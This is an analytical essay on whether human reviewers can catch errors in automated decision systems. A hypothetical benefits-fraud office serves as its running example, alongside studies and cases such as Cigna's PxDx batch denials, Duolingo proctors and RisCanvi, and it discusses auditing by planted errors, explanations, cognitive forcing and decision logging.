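This is hard to apply to real reviewers because an office seldom knows how many correct flags its staff reverse. Duolingo's proctors rejected 9% of real alerts in the first trial and 13% in the second, but Belzak and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the real alerts were wrong. If all the real alerts were correct, *h*/*f* was about 5.5 in both trials, too low to reduce total errors in the benefits office. If one in ten was wrong, and the proctors rejected those as often as they rejected the fake alerts, the ratio was about 11 in both trials, high enough to reduce total errors. The table shows what each set of rates would mean for the 1,000 flagged claims.

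| Review | Honest claimants cleared | Fraudulent claims cleared | Total errors | Damage if a wrongful suspension counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag confirmed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 340 |
| *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.02 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 268 |
| Proctors' original rates, if all genuine alerts were right | 50 | 81 | 131 | 331 |
| Proctors' later rates, if all genuine alerts were right | 71 | 117 | 146 | 262 |
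| Proctors' original rates, if one genuine alert in ten was wrong | 50 | 40 | 90 | 290 |
| Proctors' later rates, if one genuine alert in ten was wrong | 71 | 59 | 88 | 204 |

An office that counts all errors equally can't tell from these figures whether such a review would help. An office that gives wrongful suspensions five times the weight of other errors can be more confident that it would, because the review reduces the damage on either assumption, and reduces it further at the later rates. Even so, the figures may overstate the benefit, because the fake alerts concerned sessions in which the software had found nothing suspicious. A proctor may find it harder to recognise a false alarm when the candidate's typing really looks odd.

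Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, which can be harder to detect than inaccurate ones. A proctor who upheld an alert against one Chinese candidate could not see that other proctors were upholding most alerts against Chinese candidates.

### Why a better system is harder to correct

The threshold of 9 depends on how accurate the system is. If a share *p* of its flags is wrong, review reduces total errors only when *h*/*f* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. The threshold is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, and 49 for one that is right 98% of the time. Errors also become rarer as a system gets more accurate, and people tend to miss rare things more often. An office that buys a better system will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but its officers will find it harder to improve on the system's decisions.

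In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers who study oversight, describes a hypothetical AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose about 80% correctly. Suppose the tool and a doctor each judge whether patients have a certain disease, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. Among 100 patients, they will disagree on about 26. The tool will be right in about 18 of those cases and the doctor in about 8. If the doctor always overrides the tool, she will correct about 8 of its 10 errors but introduce about 18 new ones. She can improve on the tool only if she knows when to override it.

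*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better, it did 0.46 better than the people alone.

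Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks in which crowdworkers used equally accurate AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

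These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, and had AI agents find the experiments and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them probably tested models much weaker than the best ones now on sale.

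Neither analysis measures error detection directly. Most participants in the earlier experiments received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves, which is close to what the benefits officer does. But a combined result can be poor because people missed the AI's errors or because they rejected its correct answers, and it's impossible to tell which from an average. The generative AI experiments also include writing and other creative work, where there may be no error to catch. Results varied so widely in both analyses that the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

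*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects to how researchers have designed such experiments and calls on them to pay more attention to what people learn while they work with AI. On this view, participants who are new to a system may do worse than they would after months of seeing where it goes wrong. The paper also notes that people and AI reliably do better together when each judges independently and a formula combines the answers. People evidently have something to add, even if they often fail to add it when they see the machine's answer first.

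Practice alone may not be enough, though. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A benefits officer may also never find out which of her decisions were wrong. If she confirms a false accusation and the claimant doesn't appeal, she will probably remember the case as a fraud she stopped.

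People may defer even more readily to fluent AI assistants. Ortmann Lee summarises a Wharton School study in which participants could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Compared with working unaided, they scored about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time. These were puzzles rather than decisions about other people, but the results show that people can do better on average with an assistant while catching few of its errors. Given these gains and losses, participants would score higher on average with the assistant even if it were right only 40% of the time.

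Professionals have made the same mistake in higher-stakes work. Scientific American describes people who kept trusting AI's answers although they knew it could be wrong. The consequences included fines for lawyers, dismissed appeals and the firing of journalists. These cases came to light because somebody else caught the error, so they don't show how often professionals catch errors themselves.

Knowing that a system makes mistakes may still affect how people use it. In a series of medical experiments, Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*) told participants the system's error rate, expressed either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to reduce the influence of the AI's mistakes. Both groups had the same information, so the emphasis on risk probably made people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from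 wrong ones.

### Which abilities the experiments test

The experiments mostly test one of the three abilities an officer might use to review a flag, the ability to compare it with other evidence. The students could check the aid against the gauges, the proctors the alert against the video, and the hotline staff the score against the call and the records. Having something to compare with was not enough, since the students followed the aid's wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them. The proctors did better once they were instructed to look for evidence that didn't come from the software, which suggests that reviewers have to treat the comparison as their job.

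The experiments only partly test how well people assess a case. In the study of recruiters and bankers, participants saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI had used, and could only decide how much weight to give them. The proctors had to judge whether the video contained enough evidence to uphold an alert. But participants usually had to choose between accepting and rejecting, or between one applicant and another. They couldn't postpone the decision and ask for a missing document, as the officer should do when she notices that the claimant's working hours don't match. The hotline comes closest to allowing this, because sending an investigator is a way to find out more. There is little evidence on whether reviewers notice that a file is incomplete when an AI system has already given them an answer.

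Almost no research has tested whether people catch more errors when they can reconstruct how the AI reached its output. In the experiment with recruiters and bankers, both groups with AI saw how it had graded each characteristic, so we can't tell whether seeing this helped. The hotline staff saw only a score. They corrected many wrong scores without knowing how the tool had calculated them, which is evidence that reviewers can correct an output they can't reconstruct. But they didn't discover that the errors came from some database queries wrongly returning zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have noticed this if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped looking at the original records.

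## How does review become a rubber stamp, and how can that be detected?

Participants in oversight experiments rarely have a backlog or a manager who counts their decisions, but the benefits officer may have both. She might catch a wrong flag in an experiment and still confirm the same flag at work, because her employer has made confirming quicker or safer than disagreeing.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

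In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to mark claims for refusal when the test or treatment didn't match a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches.

According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds per claim, that would take about 40 hours. At five minutes per claim, it would take more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work.

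Medical skill could not have made this a real review, and the costs explain why nobody gave it more time. Former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process if a nurse and a doctor looked at it, and the tests on the PxDx list typically cost about as much. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay such claims, until doctors could refuse them without opening a file. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would mean 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. At about $135 saved per refusal, a proper review would probably have cost more than it saved. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and it expected only 5% of people to appeal.

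Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In court, Cigna (2025) has denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, but a doctor who signs refusals in bulk contributes little, whether they come from PxDx or a more advanced system.

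Policyholders sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. Cigna had argued that its medical directors' use of the system met its health plans' requirement that a medical director make the decision. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) treats an average of 1.2 seconds as too short for a doctor even to oversee the algorithm. At this stage the court had to assume that most of the allegations were true, so it made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. It also dismissed several claims by three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna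 had produced evidence that PxDx never handled their cases. The schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) put the trial in November 2027.

### Why a competent reviewer approves

Most reviewers have more time than Cigna's doctors, but milder pressure can have a similar effect. Suppose the benefits office expects 30 decisions an hour, or two minutes for each. If the officer spends ten minutes finding out that a claimant's deposit came from his former landlord, she falls four files behind. In *Bias in the Loop*, which covers American fraud examiners, Ugale (2026) describes over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable feature of how people decide under pressure. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) see the same pressure on people who review AI agents' work.

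Disagreeing often takes extra work, too. If every reversal requires a 15-minute report to a supervisor, an officer who reverses 68 flags spends 17 hours on reports. That is about half of the roughly 33 hours the office allows for all 1,000 claims, at two minutes each. A colleague who confirms every flag can use those hours to meet the target.

Reviewers who fear blame also have a reason to approve the system's decisions. Suppose an officer reads a file and thinks it 60% likely that the claimant is honest. If she clears him and he is a fraud, her name is on a decision that contradicted the system. If she confirms the flag and he is honest, the office will find out only if he appeals. Suppose 5% of wrongly accused people appeal, the same share that Cigna expected. Her risk of blame is then 40% if she clears him and 3% if she confirms the flag. An officer who cared only about avoiding blame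 would have to be more than 95% sure that a claimant was honest before clearing him. This assumes that the office discovers every fraud she misses, but if it discovered only half, she would still need to be 91% sure.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), written by a British government science adviser in a personal capacity, adds that they need real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The officer in this example can click "clear" whenever she likes, but her employer has arranged her work so that she is worse off if she does.

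Over the years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas, a type of growth, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan (2026), who cite this study in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

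Their economic model shows why an organisation might let skills fade even if it foresees the loss. The better an automated checker works, the fewer errors an extra hour of human practice prevents while the checker is working. In their example, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker no longer gives its staff any routine practice. If the checkers fail, its staff initially detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the other organisation. These figures come from assumed values, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how strong it is in practice.

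Some regulators require practice for this reason. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming the job. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but, as Gan and Gan note, doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

Some organisations may need a human reviewer mainly to sign off the AI's decisions. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Britain's safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to contest them, don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses the US Department of Homeland Security of avoiding a high-risk label for its AI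 tools by arguing that a human reviews their output. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They note that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

### Two cases from government

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servants who did these checks received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of parents, many of whom had to repay large sums over minor mistakes. The government apologised, promised compensation and resigned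 in January 2021. The inquiry dealt mainly with harsh rules and how officials enforced them, so it doesn't show how much harm better-informed reviewers could have prevented.

The second case, from the war in Gaza, is disputed. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as targets. The officers said they often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. That check would not catch a male civilian marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without records of the individual checks.

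### The nearest person takes the blame

When a partly automated system fails, people often blame the operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control protects the technological system by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level they needed and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite problems with the pipe where the accident began. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the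 headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes. But Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type, and two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be held to have failed. A benefits office would create the same situation by accepting a contract under which its officers "verify" every flag. Any wrongful suspension would then count as an officer's failure, even if she had only two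 minutes to review the case and couldn't see any bank records.

Operators don't always take the blame when a system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish suggests this was because investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. Her idea that operators tend to take the blame is also more about how people assign blame after an accident than how courts assign liability. An officer who had the file and the time to read it but never opened it deserves some of the blame she gets.

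People who have no real choice may also feel less responsible for the result. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched a delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds each time to choose a response. An AI system offered them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Only the restriction to one option clearly improved participants' decisions. Participants could always reject all the options offered, but they did so less than 2% of the time.

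If a second option is enough to make people feel responsible, giving an officer a "clear" button might make her feel that the decision is hers even if she has no information to base it on. *Don't blame me* warns designers against such pseudo-choices. It didn't test them directly, because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine rounds. The crashes were also simulated, so nobody could get hurt.

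### What ordinary records can reveal

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for it. Such evidence also matters in court. In 2023, Amsterdam's appeal judges ruled against Uber because the company couldn't show that its employees had played much more than a symbolic part. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject outputs, what reasons they give and how long they take, and also examining individual cases closely.

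Time records can prove that a review didn't happen, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but they can't prove that one did, because an officer may leave a file open while she answers her email. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available. That comparison could mislead an inspector at the benefits office, where most of the errors are in the cases of the 150 claimants who have recently moved. If an officer spends 20 minutes on each of those cases and just over two minutes on each of the others, her median is just over two minutes, and the inspector may wrongly conclude that she is hasty.

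Override rates are easy to collect. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. That test is too strict for short runs. If a system is wrong one time in ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 flags in a row are all correct. Chance is a much less plausible explanation when an officer has confirmed 1,000 flags without a reversal. But a high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good, because the officer may have reversed the wrong flags.

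Written reasons reveal more, especially if officers must give them for confirming a flag as well as for reversing it. A reason such as "Unexplained deposit, change of address" only repeats what was on the screen, while "Deposit came from former landlord, tenancy ended the same week" must have come from the file. An auditor could count how many reasons contain a fact that the system didn't supply. Officers may learn to add such details, or let an AI assistant write them, so the auditor should check some of them against the documents.

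An office can also ask officers for a judgement before they see the system's output, then record whether they change it. In the benefits office, officers receive only flagged claims, so they would know the system's output even if the score were hidden. The office would have to mix in unflagged claims. Suppose the mix includes 40 claims that later investigation shows were wrongly flagged. An officer clears 30 of them at first, but stands by only 16 of those decisions after she sees the flags. The 14 reversals suggest that she is deferring to the system. She never cleared the other 10 claims, so she may need more evidence or better training. This method takes extra time, and an officer who has already committed herself may stick to her judgement even when the system is right.

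### Planting errors

The most direct test is to plant wrong flags among the real ones and count how many the officers catch. Duolingo tested its exam proctors this way with fake alerts, and the proctors at first rejected only half of them.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. Officers in the careful office reverse half of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. Officers in the other office, told to show more independence, reverse 6.8% of all flags at random. The table compares both with an office that confirms everything.

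| | Careful office | Random office | Office that confirms everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags reversed | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Honest claimants cleared | 50 | about 7 | 0 |
| Fraudulent claims cleared | 18 | about 61 | 0 |
| Errors after review | 68 | about 154 | 100 |
| Planted wrong flags caught, out of 50 | about 25 | 3 or 4 | 0 |
| Correct decisions among 20 re-examined reversals | about 15 | about 2 | none to examine |

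An inspector who looked only at override rates couldn't tell the careful office from the random one, and would probably prefer the random office to the one that confirms everything, even though the random office makes 50% more errors. The planted flags distinguish the careful office from the random one. The careful office would catch between 18 and 32 of the 50 in more than 95% of tests, while the random office would catch more than eight in fewer than 1%.

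Judging individual officers this way is much harder. If ten officers share the 50 planted flags, each gets five. About three in ten officers who reverse flags at random will catch at least one, and nearly one in five careful officers will catch no more than one. An office would have to repeat the test many times before it could fairly use the results to judge anyone's work.

Planted wrong flags also don't show how many frauds the officers let through. To measure that, the office also has to plant flags it knows are right, and it needs many more of them. If officers reverse half of the wrong flags, their review reduces total errors only if they reverse fewer than about 5.6% of the right ones. In a test with 50 known frauds, officers who reverse 2% of right flags would wrongly clear about one fraud, and officers who reverse 5.6% would clear about three. That difference is too small to rely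 on. With 500 known frauds, they would clear about 10 and 28.

Re-examining a sample of reversals takes less work. About 15 of 20 reversals would be correct in the careful office, compared with about two of 20 in the random office. But this check can't reveal the wrong flags that officers confirmed. Finding those requires reinvestigating confirmed flags, most of which are right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends that an organisation audit about 3/*q* cases without finding an error before it drops review for a type of task, where *q* is the highest error rate it would accept. By the same arithmetic, to show that fewer than 2% of its confirmed flags were wrong, an office would have to reinvestigate about 150 in a row without finding a mistake.

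Reviewing 50 planted flags at five minutes each adds just over four hours, or only 5%, to the officers' work. Preparing the flags takes longer, because each needs a believable file and an answer that the office is sure of. The office could reuse old cases in which the claimant won an appeal, with the names changed. But people with clear evidence are probably more likely to appeal and win, so these cases may be easier to spot than the errors that officers normally miss. *Counting the Bandages* likewise warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. The office must also make sure that a planted flag never stops a real person's payment.

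The test can also change the behavior it measures. Adding 50 wrong flags to the 1,000 raises the share of wrong flags from 10% to about 14%, and people tend to notice a larger share of errors when errors are more common. This helps if the aim is to keep officers alert, which is partly why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted errors. But officers may do worse once the test ends. If managers punish officers who miss planted flags, officers may protect themselves by reversing more flags, including correct ones, which would raise the catch rate but let more frauds through.

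*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also testing reviewers periodically without the software, because a good result with it doesn't show how much of the officers' own skill remains. For example, if the benefits office relied on a tool that summarises bank records, it could plant errors in files without summaries and see whether officers still found them.

An office can plant only the kinds of errors it has thought of. If nobody there knows that the system wrongly flags 40% of people who have recently moved, the test may not include anyone who has recently moved, and officers could pass it while still confirming most of those wrong flags.

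## Can explanations, records and better design give overseers what they need?

If a benefits office plants errors and finds that its officers miss wrong flags, it then has to help them catch more. It could change what officers see, have them judge a claim before they see the system's output, or reorganise their work. Researchers have tested explanations of the system's outputs more than any other remedy.

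### What an explanation of the score adds

The officer already sees a score and three factors. A *feature-based explanation* also shows how much each factor contributed to the score. Suppose the system adds up points and flags every claim with 70 or more. Every claim starts with 20 points. The man with the returned rental deposit gets another 40 for the unexplained deposit, 20 for the change of address and 15 for the mismatch in his hours, which brings him to 95. Without the deposit he would have 55 points and no flag, so the officer knows to look into the deposit first.

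But she still can't tell whether the flag is right. The explanation doesn't include the landlord's name, because the system didn't use it. It also doesn't show that the system is wrong about 40% of people who have recently moved, and 20 points for moving may look reasonable. Most AI systems are also more complicated than a sum of points, so separate software has to estimate what each factor contributed, and its estimate may be wrong.

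Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations improve decisions. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test, with about 100 people in each version of the experiment. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In many earlier studies the AI had been far more accurate, so anything that made people follow it would have improved their results. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw which words had led to the answer were right 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks either.

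These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the beer reviews and the law school questions, people with explanations therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes in them without help. An officer who sees 40 points next to the deposit might likewise become more confident in the flag without learning anything about the deposit.

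Professionals can make the same mistake. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves an individual decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through can take a long time, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review show where the AI got its answer, but a reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the answer is right.

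Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they thought the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on fraud detection, people with AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but they had also done so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations let people check the answer.

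Checking also has to be worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), its five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

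A benefits office could apply this by linking each factor to its source document. Clicking on "unexplained deposit" would open the bank record at the line that names the landlord, and the officer could judge whether the original evidence supports the system's reason for flagging the claim. If each check took 30 seconds, she could check one factor in all 1,000 claims in about 8 hours, whereas reading every file for five minutes would take about 83 hours.

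But links cover only the factors that the system selected. They wouldn't lead the officer to a forged employer's letter if no factor concerned it, or to payslips that the office never requested. She therefore still needs access to the whole file, and she has to use it. The students in the flight simulator followed a faulty aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

Language models can now explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of such explanations depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then read an explanation, their accuracy was 49%, but they became more confident. In a second experiment with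 similar puzzles and 100 people, no form of explanation was significantly better than the answer alone.

The third experiment used law school admission questions, chosen so that the AI answered about six in ten correctly. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%, which was better than the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can check the explanation against the wording of the question. But each group had only 20 people, and those who read the explanations still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. In the benefits office, a fluent paragraph about the deposit would not replace the bank record, and AI-written accounts of a case bring further problems.

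Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. An explanation that isn't enough to decide a single claim may still help the analyst who monitors the system. If she collects the explanations for all 1,000 flags, she can see how often a change of address was the deciding factor, and then check whether those flags were correct.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display shows how likely the system is to be right about each case, which can help an officer judge how much more evidence she needs and where to spend her time. Suppose the system could divide its 1,000 flags into 500 that are 98% likely to be right and 500 that are 82% likely. The first group would contain 10 wrong flags and the second 90. If she only skimmed the first group, she could spend almost ten minutes on each claim in the second.

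This works only if the percentages are accurate. A fraud score of 95 is not a probability. Confidence figures from this kind of system are often wrong, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's figures before using them. If the benefits system were overconfident about people who have recently moved, the display would steer the officer away from the claims that contain 60 of the 100 errors.

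Experiments that showed people the AI's confidence gave mixed results. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but nobody saw the answer without the confidence, so the effect of showing the confidence is unknown. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people who read its explanations. With 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. On the law school questions, people who saw probabilities scored 47%, slightly less than people who saw only the answer.

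Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score for the puzzles under a simple rule of accepting the AI's answer when it rated one answer clearly more probable than the rest, and otherwise keeping the person's. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities. A benefits office might therefore gain more by using the AI's confidence to choose which claims officers examine than by displaying it on every screen. The claims that nobody examined would then be solely automated decisions, with the legal consequences that follow.

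### Making the reviewer judge first

Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Researchers call similar devices in software *cognitive forcing functions*. One of them makes a reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, so that she can compare the AI's output with a judgement it hasn't influenced.

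Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and for each meal they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for one meal in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

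When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The rate was 27% with the forcing devices and 49% without AI. The devices therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three devices did not differ significantly from each other.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. If the benefits office saw the same changes, its officers would clear 19 more honest claimants but 45 more fraudulent claims, so total errors would rise by 26. If a wrongful suspension counts as five times as bad as a missed fraud, total harm would still fall by the equivalent of 50 missed frauds.

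Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than the others. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove, but only those who enjoy such work also got significantly better at choosing its replacement. An office that adopts a forcing design might therefore find that it most helps the officers who enjoy demanding mental work, although many of their colleagues would have to use it too.

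A Spanish study, in a setting closer to public administration, supports having people make their own judgement before they see an AI's advice. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and officials then confirm or change the estimate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The researchers imitated this process in two experiments in which members of the public read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from a supposed AI reduced their accuracy, especially when they saw it before making their own judgement.

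Cognitive forcing, which tries to make people think harder about AI advice, doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing devices failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models, cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which helped people reject wrong suggestions for shortest routes and text corrections, but full explanations helped more.

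The benefits office would again have to mix unflagged claims into the officer's list so that she could judge each claim before knowing whether the system flagged it. If the office doesn't have time for that, it could at least ask her to write down what the bank records and letters show before she sees which factors the system selected.

### Adding a second reviewer

The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, which means that two people review each one. The second reviewer can confirm or challenge the first's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's decisions, which gives the office two judgements to compare. A second reviewer who sees the first's decision may defer to it, much as the first may have deferred to the system.

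The benefit of a second officer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose one officer with the file clears 50 of the 70 honest claimants whose files contain an innocent explanation, and 18 of the 20 fraudulent ones whose files contain a false but convincing one. That leaves 68 errors. Suppose a second officer reads the same files and does equally well, and the two officers' mistakes are unrelated. If either officer can clear a claim, they clear about 64 honest claimants and 20 fraudulent ones, which leaves 56 errors. If both have to agree, they clear only about 36 honest claimants and 16 fraudulent ones, which leaves 80 errors. The office would then have spent another 83 hours and made 12 more errors than one officer working alone.

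A supervisor could instead decide the claims the two officers disagree on. There would be about 32 of these, which would add less than three hours of work at five minutes each. But neither a second officer nor a supervisor can find an innocent explanation that isn't in the file, so 30 honest claimants would remain wrongly accused. In practice, the two officers would also tend to miss the same things, especially if both saw the score first. The EDPS gives no results from workplaces that use this kind of review.

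### Recording what the system and the reviewer saw

Suppose a tribunal finds that the man with the deposit was honest, and the office wants to know why its officer confirmed the flag. The bank record may have been missing from her screen, she may not have opened it, or she may have mistaken the landlord for an employer. The office would give officers access to the record in the first case, more time in the second, and training in the third. If it has kept only the score and the final decision, it can't tell which happened.

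A useful log would store the values the system used, its version, the score and factors it displayed, and the documents the officer opened. It would also store any judgement she made before seeing the output, her decision and her reason. With the stored values and the right version of the system, an analyst could reconstruct the flag months later, even if the office had since corrected the claimant's data. The analyst could also compare the stored values with the original records. At the child-protection hotline, such a comparison might have exposed the database queries that wrongly returned zeros.

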